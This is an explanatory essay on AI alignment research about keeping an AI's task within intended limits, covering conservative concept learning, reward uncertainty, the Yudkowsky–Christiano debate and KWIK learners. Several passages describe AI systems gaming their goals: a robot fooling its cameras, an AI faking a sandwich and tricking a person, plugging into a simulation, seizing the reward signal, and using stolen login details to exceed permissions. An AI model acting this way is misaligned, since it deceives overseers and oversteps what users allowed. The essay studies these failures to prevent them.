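# Conservative Concept Learning and Reward Uncertainty as Ways to Keep an AI's Task Within Its Limits

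## What fixes the limits of a task

Conservative concept learning and reward uncertainty are two ways to get an AI system to do a limited job without also doing a great deal that nobody asked for. Both address the fact that people who set a task leave most of its limits unstated. Conservative concept learning narrows the AI's rule for what counts as doing the job, so that the rule covers the examples people gave and little else. With reward uncertainty, the AI remains unsure what its designers want in situations they never considered, and acts cautiously there.

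The usual illustration is a request to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) as a test of whether an AI can do one large job and stop. A powerful system could satisfy the literal request by filling the reachable universe with tiny pink cars. It could also paint everything pink in case some of it turns out to be a car, or use white paint, which is cheaper and looks pink under pink light. The article, published on the alignment wiki Arbital, also lists nanomachines that keep copying themselves after the last car is done, and a second AI, built by the first, that paints the cars and then goes on making more cars.

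The white paint is a mistake about "pink" that better examples of pink would probably fix. The other plans get the cars and the colour right but go wrong on "just", as in "*just* paint the cars pink", a word the person making the request would hardly think to stress. "Just" is hard to convey because it applies to everything in the world other than the cars and the paint, none of which the request mentions. Spelling it out as "change as little as possible" creates new gaps, since an AI could comply by freezing everything within reach or by altering people's brains so that nobody notices the new colour.

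Yudkowsky's example is part of a wider proposal, described in Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, for an artificial general intelligence (a system able to do most kinds of intellectual work) that follows a series of human orders, each limited in scope. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie, in contrast to a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own. The case for genies is that users can answer the system's questions while it works, that the system needs only as much power as the job takes, and that "cure cancer without killing the patients" may be easier to specify than everything people value. The drawback is that whoever gives the orders will always be tempted to misuse the system.

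All of this assumes that a task has limits, but a task can look bounded and still have none. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* gives the example of an enchanted broomstick ordered to fill a cauldron by 1 pm. Its utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full at that hour and 0 otherwise, so the goal has a place, a deadline and a maximum score. But an agent that maximises *expected* utility maximises the probability that the cauldron is full, and that probability never quite reaches 1, because a camera may be faulty or a memory corrupt. One more bucket might raise it from 0.99 to 0.999, and another would raise it again, so the broomstick keeps adding water until the workshop floods. Telling the agent to accept any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success removes the endless incentive, but still allows it to flood the workshop, because that plan also meets the threshold.

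Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed in comments on the pink-cars article, preserved on Arbital. He argued that the request is evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. The user would reject a step with huge side effects, so the AI should learn to avoid it, and it would learn most of the items on Yudkowsky's list the same way. Yudkowsky doubted that a system could learn to predict people that completely. He thought a general habit of avoiding unnecessary effects, and of checking large ones with the user, would be much easier to get right. Christiano thought the disagreement was empirical, which seems correct. On either view, something other than the words of the request has to set the limit.

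This problem now arises in existing systems, not only in a hypothetical superintelligence. People who use coding agents rarely list what is off-limits, according to *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), so the agent has to infer the scope of even a request to tidy up. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI likewise expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling side effects.

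The *task scope* is the set of outcomes and actions that the person who set the task would accept as part of it. The *task concept* is the AI's internal rule for what counts as part of the task. Yudkowsky's *Task identification problem* treats getting the concept to match the scope as a problem of communication. *Task-scope expansion* happens when the AI treats something outside the scope as part of the task.

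### Decisions and beliefs in plain terms

Someone might ask an agent to clear the old files off an office computer. Most proposals for keeping an agent within the limits of a task like this use a small set of terms from decision theory and probability.

The agent's *world model* is the description of the world it uses to represent situations and predict what its actions will do. Here it might record each file's name, size and date of last use, and predict that deleting a file frees space. It may include nothing about the file's contents.

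A *reward function* assigns a number to what happens. A designer might give 1 point each time the AI deletes a file that nobody has opened for a year, and 0 for everything else.

A *Markov decision process* combines these parts. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For the office computer, a state is the list of files on the disk, and the actions are to delete, archive or leave a file. Deletion might succeed with probability 0.99 and fail with probability 0.01, when another program has the file open.

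A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "delete every file unopened for a year, largest first". The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards.

None of these ingredients is a limit on the task. Any limit is in the reward function. The reward is 0 for anything the designer didn't specify, and the agent treats that 0 as harmless.

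A *prior* is the probability someone gives a claim before evidence arrives, and a *posterior* is the probability they give it afterwards. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, uses the example of a friend, Jan, who may be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. If the priors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and we learn that Jan is not a conservative, we divide each of the two remaining priors by their sum, 0.8. The posteriors are then 0.625 for liberal and 0.375 for centrist. An AI can hold beliefs about its own task in the same way. It might first think it equally likely that "old" means unopened for a year or left over from a finished project, then change those probabilities when the user restores a file from the bin.

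### Three ways a boundary fails

This kind of conditioning works only on possibilities that were listed from the start. A task boundary tends to fail when the list changes, which can happen in three ways.

The file-clearing agent might find something its model has no category for, such as the disk image of a virtual machine, which stores a whole second computer as one item. Zhu and colleagues study agents in this position, using the example of a spacecraft that leaves its home planet after exploring some or all of it. Their agent gives each newly discovered state the average value of the states it already knows, assuming that unknown states are, with high probability, worth no more than that average. They prove that this agent still learns efficiently. The average is a much weaker guide to the limits of a task, because it estimates how much reward to expect in an unfamiliar state, not whether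 anyone wanted the agent to go there.

An agent can discover a new means of doing a task even when the objects involved stay the same. For example, an agent asked to delete old files might find a colleague's login details on the disk and work out that it can use them to delete files it could not otherwise touch. A rule based only on outcomes would allow this, because the old files are gone, as the user asked. Self-copying nanomachines would likewise be a new means of painting cars. Standard decision processes assume that the decision maker knows every available action from the start. *MDPs with Unawareness* (2010) drops that assumption and lets the agent discover actions by exploring, much as a mathematician searches for proof techniques in order to find a proof.

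A known category can also split. Suppose the agent begins to take account of what files contain and finds that "old files" covers both scratch files and the only copy of a password. The password was always on the disk, and the agent could always have deleted it, but now the agent distinguishes it from the scratch files.

This last change is a *refinement*, and it has an exact form. Let S be the set of states in the coarse model and S* the set in the finer one. A refinement comes with a map φ from S* to S that sends each fine state to the one coarse state it belongs to:

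φ(scratch file) = old file  
φ(only copy of a password) = old file

Each fine state maps to exactly one coarse state, though many fine states can map to the same one. Researchers more often use this map to simplify. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) merges the fine states, which it calls ground states, into fewer abstract states. Each abstract state's reward is a weighted average of the rewards of the ground states in it.

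Averaging over a coarse category can hide a harmful action. Suppose 199 of 200 old files are scratch files and the other is the password. Deleting a scratch file is worth 1, and deleting the password is worth −100. If each file has equal weight, deleting "an old file" is worth (199 − 100) / 200, or about 0.5. Because this average is positive, an agent with only the coarse category deletes all 200.

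A split can also reverse a decision with far less at stake. *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement* (Poh and Horvitz, 2013) describes a host choosing between a garden party and an indoor one, with a 0.4 chance of rain. On a scale from 0 to 1, the host rates the garden at 0 in rain and 1 in sun, and the house at 0.67 in rain and 0.57 in sun. The house wins by 0.61 to 0.60. The host then splits rain into downpour and drizzle, each with probability 0.2, and rates the garden at 0 in a downpour and 0.10 in drizzle, and the house at 0.72 in a downpour and 0.62 in drizzle. The garden now wins by 0.62 to 0.61. The forecast is the same, and the decision changed only because the host thought harder about what "rain" includes.

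Philosophers and economists have sorted these changes in similar ways. Pettigrew separates refinement, where "Jan is on the left" divides into left-libertarian and left-authoritarian, from expansion, where a new possibility falls under none of the old ones. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) builds on a model by the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø in which a person becomes aware of new acts, new consequences, or new links between the two.

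The divisions can be disputed. Chloé de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that all growth in awareness is refinement. If a model contains a catch-all category, "anything else", then every surprise divides that category more finely. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) handles new actions this way. The point is logically sound, and a designer could build an AI with such a category.

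The distinction still matters for task limits because the failures leave the AI in different positions. A system that encounters an object outside all its categories can at least register that it has no rule for it. When a category splits, a rule already exists. For example, an agent's permission to delete old files also covers an old password file unless something in the design makes the agent check whether the permission still applies, which depends on how the design drew the boundary.

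### Accepting too much and refusing too much

A task concept can differ from the task scope in two ways. In a *false acceptance*, the agent treats something outside the scope as part of the task. For example, it might delete the password. In a *false refusal*, the agent treats part of the task as outside the scope. For example, it might leave a gigabyte of junk in place because one file had an unfamiliar name.

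Reducing false acceptances tends to increase false refusals, and vice versa. For example, a user might have 1,000 files, of which they would be glad to lose 900 and want to keep 100. A rule that deletes anything unopened for six months might delete 30 wanted files (false acceptances) and leave 50 unwanted ones (false refusals). If the period were two years, the rule might delete only 5 wanted files but leave 400 unwanted ones. Changing the period only trades one error for the other because wanted and unwanted files overlap in age. An agent that deletes nothing makes no false acceptances but is useless. To reduce both errors, the agent needs more information, such as whether another copy of the file exists or what the user says when asked.

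With the information held fixed, the choice of cut-off comes down to costs, and in many tasks they are lopsided. Junk that survives today can go tomorrow, but a lost password may be lost for good. A commenter on Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* suggested writing the imbalance straight into the quantity that a learning system minimises:

100(1 − λ) × (false acceptance rate) + (1 − λ) × (false refusal rate) + λ × (complexity of the rule)

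Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much simplicity counts. Earlier in the discussion, Yudkowsky had resisted a simpler description of his idea as a classifier that avoids false acceptances while staying simple. He replied that every classifier is in some sense supposed to avoid false acceptances, and the problem is that the training examples may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed.

The office computer example supports his claim. If a false acceptance is 100 times as bad as a false refusal, an agent that minimises expected loss should delete a file only when the probability p that the user wants it gone satisfies 100(1 − p) < p, which means p above about 0.990. But if the agent's model has no finer category than "old files", and in its experience users are glad to lose 199 of every 200, it assigns p = 0.995 to each one and deletes them all, including the password.

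## Learning a goal concept that stays close to its examples

The file-clearing agent deletes the password because it learned a rule broader than its training examples. On Arbital, Yudkowsky proposes learning a *conservative concept* as a remedy, meaning a fairly simple rule that covers the positive examples and as little else as possible.

He introduces it with an example in which someone has a category of numbers in mind and answers questions about seven of them. The numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. At least four rules fit all seven answers.

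| Rule | How many numbers it accepts | What it accepts beyond the four examples |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many | −1, 21, 9⁹⁹⁹ and every other odd number |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 7, 9, 11, 15, 17 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 | 7, 11, 17 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | Nothing |

A learner that prefers the simplest rule will pick "all odd numbers". The three negative examples are all even, so "odd" already excludes them and the learner has no reason to add another condition. But the rule also accepts 9⁹⁹⁹, which has little in common with 3 or 19 except being odd. The list of four numbers is too narrow, since it can never accept anything new. Yudkowsky wants something like the two rules in the middle, which are a little more complicated than "odd" and accept far fewer numbers.

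Neither simplicity nor narrowness alone could pick out those rules. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* points out that possible concepts vastly outnumber the possible things they could sort. Even among the whole numbers from 1 to 30, the seven answers leave 23 numbers undecided, so 2²³ rules (about 8.4 million) fit the evidence, and the narrowest is the useless list.

The same choice arises when the examples are of something people want. An early proposal for giving an AI good goals was to train it on smiling faces. If the AI learns the simplest rule that separates smiles from other things, and then makes as many smiles as it can, it may turn all the matter within reach into molecule-sized smiley faces, because the same matter would make far fewer smiling people. A conservative concept might accept only smiles on the faces of living people who feel pleasure.

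Narrowness helps even when the examples are misleading. In AXRP's 2022 podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, the researcher describes a toy set of images in which every picture of a smiling person has the word "happy" written across it and every picture of an unsmiling person has "sad". A simple rule could classify these images by the word alone. A conservative rule would require both the smile and the word, so it would reject ordinary photographs of smiling people, but it wouldn't accept the word alone as a smile.

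### The burrito problem

Yudkowsky's main example is an AI that has to make a real burrito that is safe to eat. Its users show it five burritos and five other things. The simplest rule that separates them might be "looks like a burrito and consists mostly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen", which a burrito laced with botulinum toxin would also satisfy.

The users could add a botulinum burrito to the negative examples. The learner would then add the smallest condition that excludes it, perhaps "no botulinum", and might still accept a burrito containing ricin. If the users also add a ricin burrito, the rule may still accept one containing radioactive iodine-131. Each negative example removes a danger that somebody has already thought of, and designers can't be sure they have thought of them all.

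A conservative concept relies on the positive examples. None of the five good burritos contained botulinum, ricin, iodine-131 or any of the poisons nobody remembered to list, so a rule that accepts as little as possible should exclude them all. The rule must also accept a sixth burrito whose molecules differ from those of the first five, which is why Yudkowsky still requires the rule to be simple.

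Good examples also share features that don't matter. Suppose all five burritos contain black beans. The examples don't show that the beans are incidental and the absence of ricin is vital, so a narrow rule may require both and refuse a burrito with pinto beans. As with the junk files and the password, the false refusal is the less serious mistake, since the user can correct it by showing the AI one pinto-bean burrito. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts the same tradeoff for sandwiches, allowing the system to reject some good ones as long as it doesn't accept toxic or bizarre ones.

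### The object and its picture

This reasoning fails if the AI defines the concept by camera images. A safe burrito and a poisoned one can look exactly alike, so no rule about images can separate them, however narrow it is. The concept has to apply to the objects in the AI's world model that cause the images.

A commenter on Arbital relayed a case from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. Her group showed a robot what they wanted (a block put into a slot, as the commenter remembered it), trained it to recognise success, and then trained it to achieve what it recognised as success. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where its cameras showed the block in the slot. The researchers apparently fixed this by giving the robot data on its joint positions.

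Adding sensors helps only until the AI can fool those too. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), look for a goal that would hold even if an AI could fool every sensor. In their example, an AI has to put a sandwich in a room. It starts with one reference state in which a sandwich is certainly there, because the AI watched a person bring it. The AI reduces every possible state of the world to a short list of features. The closer a state's features are to those of the reference state, the higher that state's utility.

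The result then depends on which features the AI uses. Suppose it props a photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera, puts a rock of the right weight on the scale, and tricks the person in the room into pressing the "food" button. All the readings now match those of a real sandwich. But if the AI moved the camera, it would show that the photograph was only paper, whereas a real sandwich would still look like a sandwich. Features that predict *future* observations well would therefore distinguish the fake from a real sandwich.

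They would not catch an AI that unplugs its sensors and connects itself to a simulation that returns sandwich-like readings whatever the AI does next. To handle this, Taylor and colleagues suggest using features that can change only slowly. Just before the AI plugs itself in, it could still look around and see no sandwich, so its features are far from the reference state. If the features cannot change suddenly, they are still far from that state a moment later. The idea is plausible, but Taylor and colleagues had not formalised it.

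### Plans that stay ordinary

An AI could also make an ordinary burrito by unusual means, so *conservative planning* applies the idea of narrowness to the steps of a plan. Other things equal, the AI prefers steps that resemble those in plans people have already approved, or the ways such things usually come about. It buys ingredients and cooks them rather than building nanomachines to assemble a burrito atom by atom. Arbital also describes a video game in which the AI watches human players run about and then has to get a box to the far end of a room. It could use a flying helper, but a conservative plan keeps the helper on the ground, as in the examples.

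Conservative planning is meant to provide a second defence when another fails. For example, the AI's measure of side effects might have a loophole that permits turning all nearby matter into pink cars. A plan to do this would still need a step such as taking stars apart for materials. No approved plan contains anything like that, so a conservative planner would not take the step automatically.

Familiar methods can still be terrible. Arbital's example of a conservative plan for producing smiles is to give people existing drugs, such as heroin, rather than invent new ones. Yudkowsky claims only that this is closer to what people wanted than molecular smiley faces.

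Conservative planning also rules out some useful plans. One commenter on Arbital noted that a conservative agent remains at a significant disadvantage to an unrestricted one. An unusual method will sometimes be better, for example if the nanomachines would cause the fewest side effects. So Yudkowsky allows a second mode, in which the AI searches more freely, marks any unusual step and shows it to the user before acting. This keeps good unusual plans available, but it depends on the user being able to tell whether a nanomachine is safe.

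*Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* proposes a different trigger for caution, using the example of a human assistant called Ahmed. When Ahmed feels surprised or torn, he should do only what seems clearly good in all respects, or better still, stop and ask. Asking when torn catches conflicts that a comparison with past plans could miss. But an agent that is confidently wrong, like the file-clearing agent, detects no conflict. Comparing with past plans wouldn't stop it either, because whether a step counts as unusual depends on the agent's current world model, and in that model deleting the password looks exactly like the deletions its user has approved.

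### Ten thousand screwdrivers

Taylor and colleagues turned the proposal into a research problem for machine learning. Suppose designers want an AI to manufacture fairly average screwdrivers, and they give it detailed three-dimensional scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. The AI might find that extremely tiny screwdrivers are cheaper and easier to make, and the simplest description of a screwdriver may well include them. But if the concept covers only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers, the AI may report that it cannot make any, because it cannot copy one to the precision of the scan.

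If an objective depends on only some of the variables that a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values. Taylor and colleagues take this general fact about optimisation from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and it explains the tiny screwdriver. A rule that specifies a screwdriver's shape but not its size leaves the system free to shrink it to reduce cost.

The AI could make the wrong object if it simply makes whatever an ordinary classifier, trained on the 20,000 scans, most confidently labels a screwdriver. The negative examples are things like spoons and hammers, but once the AI starts designing, the classifier also has to rule out near-screwdrivers that nobody has ever made. MIRI's talk illustrates how badly classifiers can do on such cases. An image classifier correctly labelled a picture as a panda with 57% confidence, but labelled it a gibbon with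 99% confidence after researchers made a tiny, carefully chosen change to it.

Training on such *adversarial examples* helps somewhat, and a commenter on Arbital suggested that classifiers trained this way might already be finding more conservative boundaries. Taylor and colleagues were less hopeful, because people may find it hard to label the strange examples correctly, and the neural networks of the time still had further adversarial examples after training on many of them. Inferring a reward from examples doesn't solve the problem either, because the simplest reward that separates screwdrivers from other things has the same odd edge cases.

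*Generative adversarial training* seems closer to conservative concept learning. One system, the actor, makes objects and succeeds when another, the critic, cannot tell them from real training examples. This may be too hard for complex objects, because detecting a small difference is often easier than avoiding one. If the factory lacks the exact shade of paint on the original handles, the critic can reject every screwdriver it produces. A weaker critic would accept the screwdrivers, but it would also accept objects with strange features too subtle for it to notice, a problem raised in the MIRI talk for a system that draws pictures.

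Taylor and colleagues thought better anomaly detection might help. They also suggested finding the important features of the examples and making new objects that match only those features, though the method of choosing features might itself have adversarial examples. They also proposed defining the conservative concept as the set of things that are unambiguously positive.

Taylor (2016) worked out an exact rule for atypical cases in *Conservative classifiers*. For any case x, let p_train(x) be its probability in the training data and p_test(x) the probability that the system will meet it next in use. The cost of relying on the classifier for x is unknown, except that it averages at most 1 over the training data. The system relies on the classifier with probability

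π(x) = min{1, d × p_train(x) / p_test(x)}

and otherwise hands the case to a person, at a fixed cost. The number d sets how much expected cost from the classifier's mistakes the system will tolerate.

The ratio is there because an object that is rare in training can have a large cost without raising the training average much. An object that makes up one millionth of the training data could have a cost of 1,000,000 without raising the average above 1. Suppose the system expects to meet that object half the time in use. If d is 2, it relies on the classifier for that object with probability 2 × 0.000001 / 0.5, or four in a million. The expected cost from the object is then at most 0.5 × 0.000004 × 1,000,000 = 2, which equals d. An ordinary screwdriver that is equally common in training and in use has a ratio of 1, so the system relies on the classifier every time.

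The rule suits a factory that keeps designing tiny screwdrivers, since these would be rare in training and common in use. But Taylor's analysis doesn't cover the case where the system's decisions affect which objects it encounters later, as a factory's would. She also noticed that if every scan carried a date, all new objects would look different from all the old ones, and the system would reject almost everything. This is the black-bean problem again, because the rule measures how unusual an object is but not whether the differences matter.

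A conservative concept falls between the simplest possible rule and the smallest possible one, and Taylor and colleagues found it unclear what makes one of the many rules in that range "reasonable". They weren't sure that conservative concepts are a *natural kind*, a class whose members really belong together and don't just seem similar to people. If they aren't, there may be no single definition to find, and designers would have to choose a different compromise for each task.

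### Is it only a penalty on false acceptance?

A separate notion of conservatism may seem unnecessary if the loss heavily penalizes false acceptances, like the one suggested on Arbital. One commenter there asked why existing techniques of that kind wouldn't find a conservative concept by default.

The number example shows why a heavier penalty on false acceptance might not narrow the rule. "All odd numbers" classifies all seven examples correctly, so its measured rate of false acceptance is zero and even a hundredfold penalty adds nothing. That leaves only the complexity term, which is lower for "all odd numbers" than for a narrower rule. The penalty would start to narrow the rule once someone supplied a negative example such as 21, but relying on negative examples brings back the problem of the endless list of poisons. The penalty could also work if the system knew its rate of false acceptance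 across everything it might ever meet, but nobody has labels for all of that.

*Open-Category Classification* adds what is missing, a penalty on the share of *all possible inputs* that the rule claims, whether or not anyone has labelled them:

total loss = error on the examples + penalty for volume claimed + λ × complexity

For example, we can score rules about the whole numbers from 1 to 100 by adding one point for each number a rule accepts and one for each piece of its description: "odd", "prime", each end of a range, or each number on a list. "All odd numbers" then scores 50 + 1 = 51, the odd numbers from 3 to 19 score 9 + 3 = 12, the primes from 3 to 19 score 7 + 3 = 10, and a list of just the four examples scores 4 + 4 = 8. The list has the lowest score, so the learner chooses it and accepts nothing new. This supports a commenter on Arbital who doubted that the list was more complex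 than "all primes between 3 and 19", and thought it would take more numbers before defining a prime made the description simpler than a list.

Suppose people also confirm 7, 11 and 17. The list grows to seven numbers and takes 14 points, so the learner picks the primes, which take 10. But that depends on the learner needing few points to express "prime". If it has to build the idea from simpler ones, at 4 points, the primes take 13 in total, and the learner picks the odd numbers from 3 to 19, which take 12. It then accepts 9 and 15, though nobody has said anything about either.

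A rule's volume, the number of possible inputs it accepts, is hard to compute. There are more than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible colour images of just 32 by 32 pixels, too many to check one by one. *Open-Category Classification* notes that the volume is easy to compute for a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions. For a neural network, it suggests compressing images into a few features and estimating the volume over those features. It leaves even a test on very small inputs to future work.

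The volume penalty also helps exclude poisoned burritos only if the AI's description of a burrito includes what is in it. Poisoned burritos can look the same as safe ones, so if the AI describes burritos with photographs, including the poisoned ones adds no volume to the concept. If the description records the grams of every substance, a rule that allows no more ricin than the samples contained excludes a very large region.

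### When the search is strong

Even a good narrow concept may contain a few bad cases. Suppose a concept accepts a billion burrito recipes, ten of which are dangerous. An AI that picks a recipe at random has a one in a hundred million chance of getting a dangerous one. But if it looks for the cheapest recipe, and the dangerous ones are cheapest because they use spoiled meat, it will pick a dangerous one every time. Arbital raises this objection to its own proposal. The more designers rely on conservatism to stop a powerful system, the more it matters that the definition of "conservative" has no loopholes, because the system's search will tend to find them.

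Yudkowsky hopes the central idea might be simple enough to have no loopholes, but he doesn't count on it, and he suggests two further protections. The AI could flag unusual results as well as unusual steps, though this has the usual limits of asking a person. Or the definition of conservatism could treat a case as exceptional if it is the only accepted one with some special property the AI is searching for. The spoiled-meat recipe might then stand out because it is so cheap. But any outcome an AI has planned is special in that the AI planned it, so a strict enough version of this rule would forbid every plan.

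### The most probable burrito

Christiano doubted that AI designers needed a special notion of narrowness. He proposed that the AI keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" means and make the thing most likely to *be* a burrito, which can differ from the most burrito-like thing (Christiano, 2016).

Suppose the AI assigns probability 0.5 to "burrito" meaning "anything that looks like a burrito", 0.3 to "edible food wrapped in a tortilla" and 0.2 to "what a burrito shop would sell". A poisoned lookalike fits only the first meaning, so it has a 0.5 probability of being a burrito, while an ordinary burrito fits all three and has a probability of 1. The AI therefore makes the ordinary one without being told to be conservative. Christiano acknowledged that this depends on having a good distribution over meanings, but thought that Yudkowsky's approach did too.

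Yudkowsky was not convinced that the two approaches were equivalent. Suppose the positive examples are fresh burritos and the negative ones are stale. An AI that maximises the probability of a positive label might remove every trace of staleness and keep going in the same direction until it made something unlike any burrito people have eaten. A hypothesis such as "a burrito must not be too fresh" would hold it back, but only if the AI happened to consider it. Or the AI might learn to model the people who label burritos and build a weird object whose appearance makes them completely certain that it is a burrito.

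He granted that fitting many hypotheses at once might turn out to be one way to be conservative. But he thought it might be easier to build in narrowness directly for systems not far beyond human ability.

Christiano (2016) considered two cases, depending on whether people have a burrito evaluator, a process they can run to decide whether something is a burrito. Without one, designers must hope that the AI extends the concept to new cases as they intended, and Christiano felt hopeless about that. With one, "burrito" means whatever the evaluator would accept given enough time, and the AI only has to avoid mistakes in predicting the result. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, an AI rewarded for making burritos will learn it without designers building in conservatism, because making definite burritos is a reliable way to earn the reward.

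Yudkowsky questioned both parts of Christiano's argument. He thought generalising cautiously from sample burritos was much simpler than defining an ideal test for burritos, which might have to cover every poison that people could detect with unlimited computing power. He also asked whether Christiano was assuming a tamper-proof machine that an AI could not defeat by seizing control of the reward signal or using a poison its builders had never heard of.

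Christiano replied that the key question was how capable the judge needs to be. He agreed that an extremely powerful judge would be hard to build. But he found the problem much less frightening if the judge need only be modestly more powerful than the burrito maker, because it doesn't have to check every burrito. If it checks one in a hundred, it can use 50 times as much computation on each check as the maker uses on a burrito, and the checks increase the total computation by only about half. Christiano thought a modestly more powerful judge would probably be enough, though he wasn't certain.

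Their disagreement seems to depend mainly on whether a judge can recognise every bad burrito. A conservative concept is meant to work without such a judge, while Christiano's alternative needs one. In the fuller thread on Arbital, he proposed helping the judge by having it assess each step of a plan beforehand and inspect the computation that produced the plan. Even then, the maker might think of a trick that never occurs to a more capable judge, which he considered the biggest open problem for his approach.

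## Classifiers that answer only when every plausible rule agrees

A conservative concept should be narrow but still reasonable, and Taylor and colleagues could not say exactly what "reasonable" means. Learning theorists work around this by deciding in advance which rules a system may consider, then proving what follows. Some of the resulting guarantees are very strong, but they all depend on that choice of rules.

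### The smallest box around the examples

Suppose the screwdriver factory measures only length and weight, and its approved screwdrivers are 15 to 25 cm long and weigh 60 to 150 g. A *tightest-fit* learner accepts an object if both measurements fall within those ranges, and refuses everything else. On a chart of length against weight, its rule is the smallest upright rectangle that contains the approved examples. With three or more measurements, the rectangle becomes a box.

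If the true scope of the task is also a box, this learner never makes a false acceptance. Suppose the user would accept anything from 10 to 30 cm and from 40 to 200 g. That rectangle contains all the approved examples, so it must also contain the learned rectangle, which extends only as far as the examples do. The user would therefore accept anything the learner accepts. This is true even if there are only two examples and somebody picked them to mislead.

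All the learner's errors are false refusals, such as rejecting a good screwdriver 28 cm long. These errors become rare with enough examples, if the examples are a random sample of the screwdrivers the user would accept. Suppose we draw a strip along the inside of each edge of the true rectangle, just wide enough to hold a fraction ε/4 of the good screwdrivers. If every strip contains an example, the learner rejects at most a fraction ε of the good screwdrivers. The chance that m examples all fall outside a particular strip is (1 − ε/4)^m, so the chance that at least one of the four strips is empty is at most 4(1 − ε/4)^m. With ε = 0.05, 477 examples bring this below 1%.

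The guarantee against false acceptance fails if the true scope has a hole in it. Suppose the files a user was glad to lose had gone unopened for between one and six years and were between 1 kB and 40 MB in size. A 2 kB file that holds the only copy of a password and has gone unopened for three years falls inside the box, so the learner accepts it for deletion. More examples of junk can't help, because they only make the box larger. A negative example inside the box would reveal the problem, since no box would then fit the data, but the user would have to think of the password first.

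### Asking when the rules disagree

A tightest-fit learner refuses everything outside its box, including cases it has no evidence about. It could ask about those cases instead. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines KWIK learning, in which a system may output "I don't know" but may not give a wrong answer. It may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times, since otherwise it could meet the definition by never answering.

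The simplest KWIK method works from a finite list of rules:

1. Keep every rule that fits all the labelled cases so far.
2. When a new case arrives, work out what each remaining rule implies about it.
3. If they all imply the same label, give that label.
4. If they don't, abstain, get the correct label from a person, and cross out every rule that implied something else.

Taylor and colleagues illustrate this with an old parable about the US army, which supposedly trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well, because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days, and it had learned to detect brightness. They add a similar story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory's classifier identified insects on microscope slides by the size of the bubbles, because different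 insects had been put on slides on different days.

At least four simple rules fit the army's photographs:

| A picture shows a Soviet tank if… | Soviet, sunny (training) | American, cloudy (training) | American, sunny (new) | Soviet, cloudy (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the tank has a Soviet design | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| the picture is bright | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| both are true | Yes | No | No | No |
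| either is true | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary learner picks one of these rules, probably brightness, while a KWIK learner keeps all four. When it is shown an American tank in the sun, two rules imply "Soviet" and two imply "American", so it abstains. A person labels the picture "American", which eliminates the second and fourth rules. The first and third give different answers for a Soviet tank under cloud, so the learner also abstains when it is shown one. The person labels that picture "Soviet", which leaves only the first rule. The learner now classifies all four kinds of picture correctly, after two questions and no mistakes.

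With N rules, the learner needs at most N − 1 questions. It abstains and asks for the label only when at least two remaining rules disagree, so each answer eliminates at least one rule. The correct rule always matches the label, so it is never eliminated. After N − 1 eliminations, only the correct rule is left, and the learner stops asking.

Li and colleagues give the example of a bar with one customer who starts fights and another who prevents them. With ten customers, there are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the learner needs at most 89 questions to predict which groups will fight. If it memorised the result for each group, it might need 1,024.

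The limit is less reassuring when the list of rules is long, because the learner doesn't choose which cases arrive and an answer may eliminate only one rule. If each answer eliminated half the rules, 20 questions would be enough for a million of them. But with a million files and a million rules, each rule could forbid deleting a different file and permit deleting the rest. The rules would then disagree about every file, and the learner might have to ask 999,999 times to protect a single password.

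The limit of N − 1 also assumes that each rule gives a definite label and that the labels contain no errors. Learning takes many more observations when outcomes are random. To estimate a biased coin's chance of heads to within ε, with probability of failure at most δ, Li and colleagues' method uses (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) tosses, or about 1,060 for an error of at most 0.05 and a 1% chance of failure.

In return, the guarantee holds for any sequence of cases, even one an adversary picks. This matters for an agent whose decisions affect which cases it meets next, a situation Taylor's rule for atypical cases did not cover. In the tank story, the Soviets might start disguising their tanks once they learn about the classifier. Taylor and colleagues found *conformal prediction* too weak for such uses. It gives each case a set of possible labels that, under certain conditions, contains the right one about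 95% of the time. With 200 old files, that would allow about ten errors, and one of them might involve the password.

The KWIK learner also asks only about cases that come up. Other *active learners* choose their own questions and might make up a picture of an American tank in the sun to settle the matter early. That can save time, but *Reliable prediction*, a page from the alignment wiki, warns that these learners may ask people "weird" questions that aren't very informative.

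An agent that abstains still needs a policy for what to do next. Li and colleagues had exploration in mind. In their example, an agent travels repeatedly between two points and learns what each stretch of road costs. It assumes an unknown stretch is free until it learns otherwise, which encourages it to try that stretch. This works well for finding the cheapest route, but an agent with a limited task should instead treat unknown cases as out of bounds until somebody answers.

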